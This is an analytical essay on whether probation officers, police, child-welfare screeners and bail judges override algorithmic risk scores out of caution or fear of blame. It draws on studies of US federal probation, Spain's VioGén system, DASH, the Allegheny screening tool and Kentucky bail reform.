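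Extra supervision could still hide a smaller difference in risk between the people officers raised and those they left alone. Suppose that 13 per cent of the low-rated people whom officers raised would have been rearrested within two years without extra supervision, and that supervision nearly halved this rate. The rate would then be close to the 7.4 per cent in the records, even though the officers had picked people who were about twice as likely to be rearrested as those they left alone. Closer supervision may also detect more offences, which would make raised people look more dangerous than they are. To measure the officers' skill, an agency would have to let them choose whom to raise and then give extra supervision to a random half of those chosen.

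Officers lowered few ratings. They moved 175 people down to the low category, most of them from low/moderate. Police arrested 9.7 per cent of them within two years, compared with about 17.5 per cent of matched low/moderate people whose ratings stayed the same. Extra supervision can't explain the lower rate, because a lower rating normally brings less supervision. Officers therefore appear to have had better evidence when they lowered a rating than when they raised one.

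Fear of blame would produce this difference, but so would a sincere belief that misses are far worse than unneeded interventions. The finding is also based on only about 17 arrests.

### More serious crimes

Arrest figures that count every crime equally cannot show whether officers raised ratings because they expected more serious crimes. Federal officers' use of the sex-offence policy fits this explanation, but their discretionary overrides fit it less well. They made discretionary overrides for about 8 per cent of people under supervision for violence, 6 per cent for financial offences and 4.5 per cent for drug offences. These rates vary less than the seriousness of the crimes. People convicted of fraud may often start in the low category, where officers raise ratings most, and this could explain part of the rate for financial offences.

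In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied 40,539 people in Ontario and looked at the more serious crimes separately. Staff overrode the inventory's rating in 15.4 per cent of cases and raised it in 94.1 per cent of those. The adjusted ratings generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

Orton's earlier master's thesis on the same records, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), reports an exception among people convicted of violent or sexual offences. For this group, the adjusted ratings predicted sexual reoffending slightly better than the original ratings, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The original ratings were significantly better at predicting general, violent and non-violent reoffending. Staff may have been trying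 to predict sexual crimes, and slightly improved those predictions while making the others worse.

*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that a general Canadian risk tool predicted sexual reoffending with an AUC of 0.74 among people convicted of sex offences. Staff overrides made the tool less accurate, especially for this group, because staff raised ratings too much. Only 3.7 per cent of this group went on to commit another recorded sexual offence. Staff also took account of characteristics unrelated to risk.

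Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied 388 young people in Canada, about half of whom had committed sex offences. As Cohen and colleagues summarise the results, staff overrode the risk tool's rating for 74 per cent of those with sex offences and 42 per cent of the others, raising it every time. The staff's ratings predicted violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending less well than the tool's did.

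In Minnesota, a committee of five sets the risk level of people leaving prison after a sex offence. That level determines how widely the authorities warn the community. The members are the head of the prison or treatment facility, a law-enforcement officer, a treatment professional, a caseworker and a victim-services professional. Duwe and Rocque (2018) found that the committees overrode the actuarial tool in about half of cases and that this made predictions of sexual reoffending significantly worse, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*. Police arrested 26 of the 650 people in the full sample for a new sex offence within four years, so the estimate of this loss in accuracy is uncertain. Committee members may fear blame less than an officer who decides alone because they share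 responsibility, but the study had no lone decision-makers to compare them with. The summary doesn't report how many overrides raised the risk level.

Together, these studies give little reason to think that officials are giving up general accuracy to predict the worst crimes better. They do not settle whether an official is right to act on a lower probability when the possible crime is worse.

### How far the pattern extends

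The table below includes studies that report how many ratings staff raised and how many they lowered. In one, youth workers at a youth centre in a metropolitan region of Québec assessed 597 sentenced young people. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018), in the last row, covers Canadians on probation or released from custody.

| Study or setting | People | Raised | Lowered | Share of overrides that went up |
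|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 14.5% | 0.9% | 94% |
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 90% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 | about 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Québec youth centre | 597 | 30.3% | 3.2% | 91% |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 39% |

In the first five rows, staff raised at least nine ratings for every one they lowered. How often they overrode ratings varied much more, and the rate can differ between offices in the same state. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found that staff across Ohio overrode about 7 per cent of young people's ratings, with some counties doing so more than others.

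Overrides vary more in their effect on accuracy than in their direction. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) with the original ratings to 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646) with the adjusted ones, and the two intervals barely overlap.

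This fall probably exaggerates how much accuracy agencies lose, because an AUC calculated only among overridden people drops whenever staff move many of them into the same category. Studies that compared everyone's original and adjusted ratings found milder results, though none found a clear overall improvement. Orton and colleagues still found a loss, as did Wormith and colleagues. In Ohio, the original ratings were better predictors, but Cohen and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant. At the Québec youth centre, AUC rose slightly after overrides, by 0.005 to 0.046, which could also be chance.

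Some of the researchers had a stake in the tools they tested. Orton and colleagues disclose that Wormith, a co-author of both the 2012 and 2021 studies, received royalties from one tool in this family. Lowenkamp, a co-author of the 2020 federal study, had helped to build the federal tool. These ties might have influenced how the two researchers interpreted a drop in accuracy, but they probably did not affect the counts of raised and lowered ratings, which came from official files.

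### Where staff lowered more ratings than they raised

The staff in Guay and Parent's study made 237 overrides, lowering 144 ratings and raising 93. They lowered the rating of about one person in 25, compared with one in a thousand in the federal system. Chappell, Maggard and Higgins also found that upward overrides were not more common than downward ones in their study of juvenile detention screening. Letting people correct a score therefore does not always lead to more upward than downward overrides.

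The title of Guay and Parent's paper refers to an old example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Such facts can justify changing a rating in either direction. Orton and colleagues suggest that an assessor might lower the rating of a high scorer who is physically incapacitated, or raise a rating when the tool omits something driving a person's offending.

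Few of the overrides in Guay and Parent's sample seem to have rested on facts as decisive as a broken leg. The AUC among overridden people fell there too, even though officials had lowered most of their ratings, so a loss of accuracy is weak evidence that officials fear blame.

Guay and Parent suggested that some staff lower a rating to spare a person frequent treatment and supervision. A senior manager at the Québec youth centre similarly said that youth workers had used overrides to adjust how intensively they worked with a young person. In both accounts, staff choose the rating that produces the amount of supervision they want.

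In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) examined the records of 15,744 adults in Québec and found that overrides were rare and occurred in a few combinations of circumstances. They think that staff override a score when they see a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and what managing that person will require. For example, an officer may agree that a man is unlikely to reoffend but still want weekly meetings with him because he is homeless and mentally ill. Classifying him as high risk may be the only way to arrange those meetings.

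Federal officers also raised ratings because electronic monitoring or collecting fines would take more work. These overrides reflect the work a case requires rather than a prediction of reoffending, so later arrests are the wrong test of them. Fear of blame isn't needed to explain them either. But if staff were only matching ratings to workload, they should sometimes have decided that people with high scores needed little attention, and federal officers almost never did.

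### Inspections in England and Wales

Inspectors found that probation staff in England and Wales adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28 per cent of cases in 2024, down from 60 per cent in 2018–19, according to National Audit Office figures in Civil Service World's *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme*. This might seem to conflict with a general tendency towards caution. The audit office attributed the service's worsening performance to inexperienced staff and gaps in important roles.

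HM Inspectorate of Probation examined 64 cases from South West England that began in spring 2025. Almost all staff believed they had the skills they needed, but they did not always manage risk effectively. The Justice Gap's *Youth offending services struggling to tackle youth safety, criminal exploitation and trauma* reports that heavy workloads and staffing problems led staff in youth offending services to identify risk inaccurately in a minority of cases.

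These findings measure the quality of assessments, so the 28 per cent figure doesn't show that staff rate risk too low. An assessment can be inadequate because the officer missed a danger, exaggerated one or never contacted the police for information. Inspectors may also notice missed dangers more readily than exaggerated ones, because they review how well the service kept people safe.

### What the files reveal about motive

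Clinicians and researchers can disagree about an override even when they have the same file. The Static-99 is a points-based tool for people convicted of sex offences. When researchers reassessed 92 people whom clinicians had already scored, the decision to override was the only item with unacceptably low agreement (a coefficient of 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement). Only the clinicians would have faced consequences for underestimating someone's risk, so fear of blame might partly explain the difference. But the clinicians may also have known things that were not in the files, or the guidance on when to override may have been too vague to apply consistently.

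Stereotypes are another possible influence. Among youths with the same initial rating, workers at the Québec youth centre were more likely to raise the ratings of Black youths and lower those of White youths, though the associations were small. In the federal system, White people made up 35 per cent of the caseload but 44 per cent of those with discretionary overrides, so any racial pattern evidently differs between agencies.

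Override records also miss some of the caution they are supposed to measure. An officer who wants a higher rating may not need an override, because she can raise the score by marking a doubtful item on the form as present. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might manipulate scores in this way if agencies banned overrides. An office may have few overrides because staff trust the tool or because they have learned to fill in the form to get the rating they want.

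Researchers could learn more about blame if agencies linked each override to the officer's recent experiences. If officers raised more ratings after a publicised killing by someone on a colleague's caseload, while the people they assessed stayed the same, fear of blame would be a plausible cause. But the killing might also have made officers sincerely more concerned about the harm that can follow when they rate someone's risk too low. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether an officer could expect blame for the next such mistake, and a form that asks only for a new category and a reason does not record that.

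## Override records from police and child protection

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner, a computer assigns her a risk level. The police officer handling the case may raise that level but not lower it, so every override is upward, whatever the officer fears or believes. Probation staff could lower a rating, though they seldom did. In policing and child protection, written rules often determine the direction of an override.

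### How VioGén rates a case

Suppose a woman in Spain named Marta tells the police that her husband has threatened to kill her. Before she leaves the station, an officer has to assess her risk in a national system called VioGén. Spain's Interior Ministry launched it in July 2007 to track cases of violence by men against their current or former partners. The officer fills in a form called the VPR. The version in the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020) has 35 indicators. They cover the history of violence, the man's behaviour and record, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances, such as whether she told him in the past six months that she wanted to leave. The last indicator is whether she thinks he could kill her.

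In VioGén, the officer marks each indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know", and a fixed formula turns the answers into a risk level. The system does not use machine learning. Under the current rules, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), it doesn't learn from its results and its cutoffs don't shift as officers use it.

The police must take certain measures at each level. The table summarises the main ones listed in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a ministry handbook from when VioGén had five levels.

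| Level | Main police duties in 2018 | Next reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The same help as for anyone reporting a crime, plus safety advice | No fixed deadline given |
| Low | A 24-hour contact number, occasional calls, a warning to the man that she has police protection | 60 days |
| Medium | An interview in person, occasional patrols near her home and work, an escort to court if needed | 30 days |
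| High | Frequent patrols, pressure on her to move somewhere safer, a request for an electronic tag on the man | 7 days |
| Extreme | A permanent guard for her and close tracking of him | 72 hours |

Officers reassess active cases with a second form, the VPER, which also counts favourable signs, such as the man keeping his distance or joining a support programme. If enough of these appear, the formula can lower the risk level.

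The system's designers also built caution into the formula. González Álvarez and colleagues report that the researchers who set the cutoffs took special care to keep misses rare in the lowest levels. The ministry later studied killings by partners and added a second formula, the H-Scale. It automatically rechecks cases that the main formula rated negligible, low or medium, and raises those with signs of lethal danger to medium or high. The 2020 guide describes no similar check for cases rated too high. It also advises caution about the H-Scale's results because killings are hard to predict.

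If the H-Scale moves Marta from low to medium, her officer may see no need for an override. The records will then show that the officer agreed with the computer, although the ministry, out of caution, had already raised the rating through the scale.

### How often officers accept the result

At the end of an assessment, VioGén displays the risk level and the officer states whether she agrees. Auditors and journalists have often repeated that officers agree about 95 per cent of the time. In their handbook, González Álvarez and colleagues credit this figure to a doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita (2014), who also contributed to the handbook.

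The figure is therefore at least twelve years old. It predates the ministry's 2016 forms, as well as the H-Scale and the 2025 rules, so it describes how officers responded to a different formula. Officers may now agree with the rating more often because the H-Scale raises some doubtful cases for them, or less often because press coverage of killings has made them distrust low ratings.

Even a current figure would be hard to interpret, because the officer who accepts the result also supplied the answers that produced it. Officers may complete the VPR as many times as they need within 72 hours, before sending the final police report to the court. Only the last version goes into that report. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad says repeating the form lets officers replace "don't know" answers with facts. But it also lets them adjust doubtful answers until they get the level they want, as probation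 officers can, without recording an override.

Something like this may happen at reassessment. When researchers checked the VPER against new cases, the spread of cases across the levels differed somewhat from what they had found when building the form, and the fit was better at the lower levels. González Álvarez and colleagues were not surprised by the difference, which they attributed largely to experienced officers using the system according to their own best judgment. They don't report whether this judgment tended to raise or lower the results.

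### Whether officers may lower a level

Descriptions of VioGén differ on which way officers may change the automatic result. González Álvarez and colleagues write that an officer who disagrees with the result may assign whichever level she considers most appropriate, and they mention no limit on direction. The 2020 guide states that officers may correct the result "al alza" (upwards).

The 2025 instruction contains both kinds of wording, which may explain some of the confusion. Its opening definitions allow officers to modify the result when they have information that justifies it, without specifying a direction. The operative rules, in section 3.8 on the first assessment and section 6.2 on reassessments, allow officers to raise the level but give them no power to lower it. Since 2020 at the latest, then, officers have been able to override VioGén only upwards. The rule in force when Zurita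 collected his data is less clear, so the 5 per cent of disagreements in his figure may not all have been upratings.

For an initial assessment, the officer also needs a reason that the form doesn't already cover, because section 3.8 refers to signs of danger that the indicators do not reflect. American federal probation officers, by contrast, mostly justified their discretionary overrides with problems that their form had already counted, such as drug use. If Spanish officers follow the rule, their upratings should contain more new information than the American overrides did. Researchers could check this with the reasons that officers enter when they disagree with the form, together with records of what happened to the women afterwards.

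The ban on lowering a level means an officer can't be blamed for overruling a high score. It also means she can't correct a level that is obviously too high, except by changing the answers on the form or waiting for the next reassessment. That is a small loss if officers would almost never lower a level anyway, as in American federal probation.

### The killings that VioGén rated as low risk

In July 2024 The New York Times published "An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her", by Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré. The article cited a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. It separately reported that men had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. Some later texts wrongly combine the two numbers into "55 of 247", which makes the share of killings with negligible or low ratings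 look like 22 per cent instead of 56 per cent.

Most women in the system have a low or negligible rating, so the 56 per cent does not prove that the ratings are useless. These women made up 84 per cent of active cases on 31 October 2026, according to Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*. If ratings had nothing to do with the risk of being killed, about 82 of the 98 women would have had a low or negligible rating, and 16 a higher one. The review found 55 and 43. By this rough comparison, women with higher ratings were about four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones. The true difference in danger may be larger, since women with higher ratings also had more police protection. But the killings are older than the caseload figures, and a count of active cases on one day gives extra weight to cases that stay open for a long time.

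A formula can therefore separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones and still miss most killings, as in the thousand-person example earlier. In all 55 cases, an officer had the chance to raise the woman's rating, but it was still in the bottom two levels afterward. If officers had a strong general tendency to raise doubtful cases, fewer women should have been left there. But the review covers only women who died, so it can't show how many others officers moved out of those levels.

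The headline also illustrates how a score can protect an official from blame. It attributes the mistake to the algorithm, although an officer had answered the questions and accepted the result. One headline is weak evidence of how inquiries and employers treat officers, but a Spanish officer who accepts a low rating can at least hope that critics will blame the software.

### Removing the lowest category

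In January 2025, Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad signed a new instruction that abolished the negligible level, so every woman the police assess now has at least a low rating. The rules took effect on 30 June with the launch of a rebuilt system, VioGén 2.

Removing the negligible level moved many women into a higher risk category, though no officer had overridden a score and there was no new evidence about the women themselves. It also changed how police close cases. Under the 2020 rules, they could close a negligible-risk case if no court measures were in force and the circumstances didn't make closing it unwise. To close a low-risk case, they first had to contact the woman at least once and reassess her. Police must now take both steps before closing any case in the ordinary way.

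The instruction gives two reasons for the change. The new scale fits the risk that the system detects more closely, and the old label, which in Spanish meant that no risk had been detected, seemed inconsistent with later events, since some of these cases led to assaults that could be serious. The new low level represents the risk to an average woman who has reported abuse, while the old negligible level represented the risk in the general population.

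Fear of blame could explain this decision. After an attack, a ministry would find it very hard to defend a label meaning "no risk detected", whereas with "low" it could say that the attack was unlikely but possible. But dropping the label also makes sense even if nobody fears blame. A woman who has just reported her husband is at higher risk than a woman chosen at random, and telling her that police have detected no risk could make her careless. The instruction's wording fits both motives, and so does its timing, since it followed both critical press coverage and several years of research on killings.

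The current rules also treat increases and decreases differently in what police report to the court. In 2018, according to González Álvarez and colleagues, police told the court and the prosecutor when a reassessment changed the risk level in either direction. Now they report the result only if the level has risen. A judge who has seen an early "high" rating may therefore never learn that it later fell, unless somebody asks.

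On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced another revision of VioGén 2, a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). Two days later, Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry had analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders but was still preparing the protocol, and that the next government would have to put it into effect.

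Studying killings is a sensible way to find warning signs that the present form overlooks. But a sign that appears in most killings helps predict them only if it is much rarer in the roughly 100,000 active cases where nobody is killed. Controlling a partner's money, for example, may be common in both. If so, adding it to the form would raise many ratings and prevent few deaths, unless the formula gave it very little weight.

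### DASH: grades without a score

Since 2009, officers in most police forces in England and Wales have instead graded domestic-abuse risk themselves. An officer who attends an incident goes through the DASH form (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence), which has more than two dozen questions, and then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. No formula converts the answers into a grade, so the officer has no score to override. Researchers have to look for excess caution by comparing officers' grades with what happened later.

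In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta, Ivandic and Kirchmaier (2021) used Greater Manchester Police records to compare officers' risk grades with later violence. They found that the grades were less accurate than predicting no further violence for anyone. Violence followed cases that officers had not graded high about as often as it followed cases in general.

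Even useful grades could produce these poor results. Suppose violence follows 100 of 1,000 incidents, and officers grade 100 incidents as high, of which 20 are followed by violence, twice the average rate. The officers are then right about 20 high-risk cases and 820 others, or 840 in all, while the rule that predicts no violence is right 900 times. Among the 900 cases not graded high, 8.9 per cent are followed by violence, which is close to the overall 10 per cent. Officers who deliberately accept unneeded interventions to avoid misses will score badly on plain accuracy.

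Grogger and colleagues also gave the answers on the same DASH forms to machine-learning models, weighting missed violence more heavily than unneeded interventions. The models predicted violence better than the officers did. Models that used two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the DASH answers to them helped very little. Caution alone can't explain the gap between officers and models, because the models were also weighted toward caution. The officers were either drawing poor conclusions from the answers or paying attention to things that didn't predict violence.

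Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, which used about 350,000 incidents from one large British force. Their statistical model had an AUC of 0.75 for violence between partners, a clear improvement on DASH. Its most useful inputs came from police records, above all the time since the last incident, and the DASH answers added almost nothing.

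One reason may be that the answers depend partly on who asks the questions. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023) found in *The "Officer Effect" in Risk Assessment for Domestic Abuse* that the attending officer influenced what victims' forms recorded. An officer may skip a question, rush it or soften it, and a frightened victim may tell one officer something she would not tell another. The same problem could affect VioGén, whose formula also relies on answers that officers enter. The formula ensures that identical answers are treated identically, but not that officers collect them in the same way.

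Researchers can learn little about fear of blame from DASH data. Officers who feared blame would probably grade many cases high, but a high grade also commits specialist staff and other agencies to further work. Without a score to compare with each grade, researchers can't tell whether officers are raising their estimate of the risk, lowering it to save work, or guessing badly.

Hampshire and Thames Valley police have developed a tool that could allow such a comparison. Their Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) uses machine learning to estimate the likelihood of serious harm. (The College of Policing's similarly named DARA is a questionnaire that replaces the DASH form, not a predictive model.) The two forces intend officers to consider DARAT's estimate alongside their own assessment and to make the final decision on the grade themselves.

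If officers use the tool this way, any grade that differs from the estimate is recorded as a departure from it. By the earlier reasoning, this would make low grades riskier for the officer when the tool's estimate is high and safer when it is low. Forces could test this by having the tool calculate estimates for some months without showing them to officers, then showing them and comparing officers' grades from the two periods.

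### Allegheny County: departures in both directions

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score when they decide whether to investigate a report ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a number from 1 to 20, which a regression model calculates from records the county already holds on the family. Staff don't fill in a form to get the score, so they can't change it by changing an answer.

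The score never changes, so an override here means acting against it. Above a cutoff near the top of the scale, the county investigates by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. When the tool was new, no equivalent rule applied to investigating a family with a low score. A screener who wanted to leave a high-scoring family alone therefore had to persuade a supervisor, who might also face blame if the child came to harm.

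Under these conditions, fear of blame should make staff resist low scores much more than high ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe a technical fault that let them study how staff used the scores. For some time, the live system had fed wrong values into the model for some families, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low and didn't know which ones were wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores the model should have displayed and compared both sets with the decisions staff had made.

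Suppose two reports both displayed a score of 18, but the model should have given 18 to the first family and 12 to the second. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would be equally likely to investigate either family, while staff who used other information well would be less likely to investigate the second. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the second pattern. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

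Staff departed from the scores in both directions, investigating some families whose scores were too low and declining to investigate some whose scores were too high. They could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up many of the county's records themselves. For example, a screener who could see that a father had been in jail could consider that even if the score didn't reflect it.

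This is some of the best evidence that officials can override a tool sensibly. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues judged a displayed score to be wrong by comparing it with the model's own corrected score, which may itself be a poor estimate of the danger to a child. The study therefore shows that staff noticed some of the facts the model uses, but not that they were right when they disagreed with a correctly calculated score. It also doesn't measure blame, and staff may still have been more cautious than the public would want even if they could tell a plausible high score from an implausible one.

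Still, it shows that these screeners neither accepted whatever the computer displayed, as automation bias would predict, nor departed from it only to be stricter. A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), is consistent with this. It examined four years of the county's decisions and found that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and White children. The actual gap was 9 points. Staff could have narrowed it by screening out more high-scoring Black families, by investigating more low-scoring White ones, or both, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of departure was more common.

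### Why some systems look cautious and others compliant

Spanish police and American federal probation officers change risk ratings at about the same rate if policy overrides are excluded. The police accept 95 per cent of results, and the probation officers changed only 5.1 per cent of ratings. Much of the apparent contrast between the two groups comes from comparing the Spanish acceptance rate with the finding that American officers raise almost every rating they change, which measures the direction of changes rather than their frequency.

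How often officials accept a score is separate from which way they change it when they disagree. An office can accept almost every score and still raise nearly every rating it changes. VioGén's acceptance rate is therefore no evidence that Spanish police are less cautious than American probation officers. Under VioGén's current rules, the direction of the Spanish overrides doesn't show that the two groups are equally cautious either.

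The rules differ enough to account for a good deal of what the records contain.

| System | What the official starts from | Raising the risk | Lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal probation | Points-based score | Written reason and approval | Written reason and approval |
| VioGén | Fixed formula | Allowed | Not allowed |
| DASH | No score | Officer chooses the grade | Officer chooses the grade |
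| Allegheny | Statistical model | Staff may investigate despite a low score | Approval needed for the highest scores |

Only the federal probation system has formal rules that treat raising and lowering a rating alike, yet its officers raised 98 per cent of the ratings they changed at their own discretion. The probation records are therefore better evidence of a preference for caution than anything from VioGén.

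Officials also have less need to override a score when they can be careful in other ways. A Spanish officer worried about Marta can add protective measures without changing her risk level, because the 2025 instruction treats the listed duties as a minimum. VioGén can also flag a case as potentially lethal while leaving its risk level at medium. Probation officers may have no alternative but to raise the rating. Officials in two offices could therefore be equally afraid of underestimating a risk, but those with fewer alternatives would record more overrides.

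The amount of work that follows an uprating also matters. Moving a woman to the extreme level in Spain commits the police to guarding her permanently, and the instruction has a procedure for officers whose units can't supply what a level requires. Raising a low-risk probationer to high added about two contacts a month. VioGén could be used to test whether the extra work restrains officers, as the earlier calculations predict, because moving a case from negligible to low used to add very little work, while moving one from high to extreme adds a great deal. If the work does restrain officers, upratings should have been concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

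Allegheny's staff may have departed from the score in both directions partly because they had good information. A screener has just listened to someone describe the child's situation, whereas the model relies on old records. Discussions with a supervisor may also have made it safer to reject a high score, since two people then shared the decision. Screeners describe the pressures on them in later interviews, but the records alone can't separate the effect of better information from that of shared responsibility.

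Blame may also work through these rules rather than through individual officers. If an agency forbids lowering a risk level, abolishes its lowest category or requires a signature for leniency, its staff can accept nearly every score and still treat more people as dangerous than they would under neutral rules. A low override rate in such an agency may only reflect the caution of the people who wrote the rules.

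## Natural experiments with bail judges and child-protection agencies

A natural experiment is an event or new rule, outside researchers' control, that changes one part of people's situation and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can use natural experiments to see how officials behave when their exposure to blame changes but their cases do not.

The best examples involving risk scores come from American bail judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return to court or must first put up money, and defendants who can't pay stay in jail. The scores predict pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

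### Kentucky's recommendation of leniency

In Kentucky in 2011, a judge usually set bail by telephone in a few minutes. A court employee described the case and could add a risk level. This level came from a checklist with a maximum of 24 points, where 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

On 8 June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, required the call to include the risk level. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The legislature wanted a large change, since about 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent.

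Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used more than a million Kentucky cases to study the law's effects. Judges changed how they set bail, but only slightly more people got out of jail before trial, probably because many defendants would have paid bail anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky's law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. A new law may give judges a good excuse for leniency that weakens as the law becomes familiar. But judges may also have reacted to the rise in pretrial crime or returned to habit. Kentucky also stopped using this version of the checklist in July 2013, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

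### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky calculated its scores in the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, and judges could already hear the risk levels before the law. The recommendation therefore contained no new information about the defendant for a judge who was already using those levels. If scores influence judges only by informing them, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions. If it protected judges from blame, they should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants but not with high-risk ones.

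The results fit the second prediction. In about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31 per cent, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

Some of this rise could still reflect new information, because before the law court employees could leave the risk level out of the call. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above each cutoff. People with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky, but 13 points counts as moderate risk and 14 as high. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail to people just below the cutoff.

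| Cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (13 v. 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate (5 v. 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

People on the two sides of the moderate/high cutoff had different labels both before and after the law. After it, they also differed in whether the judge had a recommendation to release them, so the increase of 6.2 points is a first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

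The low/moderate cutoff helps correct this estimate because the law recommended leniency on both sides of it. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges had granted release without money bail to only 16 per cent of people with a risk score of 14, so the recommendation made lenient decisions about 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases.

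Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see with little need for a checklist that these people were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier gaps are imprecise. The law also changed much else, including which offences led to arrest, though Albright excluded the cases affected by that change. The main uncertainty is the judges' motive, because Albright observed decisions but not blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature or to avoid having to give a reason. Albright suggests in the April 2025 paper that recommendations reduce judges' "liability", but writes in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website only that they may change "the cost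 of certain decisions".

A Milwaukee case shows how liability could work. Albright describes calls to remove the district attorney after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

Kentucky judges became more lenient after the law, but they still required money bail or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where it recommended leniency. The earlier calculations predicted this combination for officials whom a low score protects from some, but not all, of the blame for a miss.

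### Judges who override in both directions

Kentucky never recommended detention, so its records can't show how judges treat a warning that someone is dangerous. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that had developed its own points-based score, which recommended either release or detention. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

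Out of every 1,000 defendants, the tool recommended releasing about 840 and detaining about 160. Judges overrode about 100 of the recommendations to release (12 per cent) and about 86 of those to detain (54 per cent). Slightly more than half of the overrides were therefore cautious, compared with about 99 per cent in federal probation.

These figures may understate how cautious the judges meant to be. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he eventually paid money bail, and as detained if he could not. If a judge set a high bail for a defendant with a "detain" recommendation and the defendant's family paid it, the judge would appear lenient.

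Pretrial officers in the same city asked the judge to override the tool in about 8 per cent of cases, almost always to request detention. Officers needed a supervisor's approval and could make requests only in specific situations, whereas judges could override for any reason and had legal instructions to release most defendants. These different rules could explain much of the contrast between the two groups, even if both feared blame equally.

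Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges' overrides improved on the tool. A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so they compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could use the results of judges who released nearly everyone to help estimate what detained people would have done if released.

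By this measure, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. The average judge's overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 14 points).

These results provide little evidence about fear of blame, because a judge who was too strict but ranked defendants correctly by risk would do as well as the tool if it released the same share of defendants as she did.

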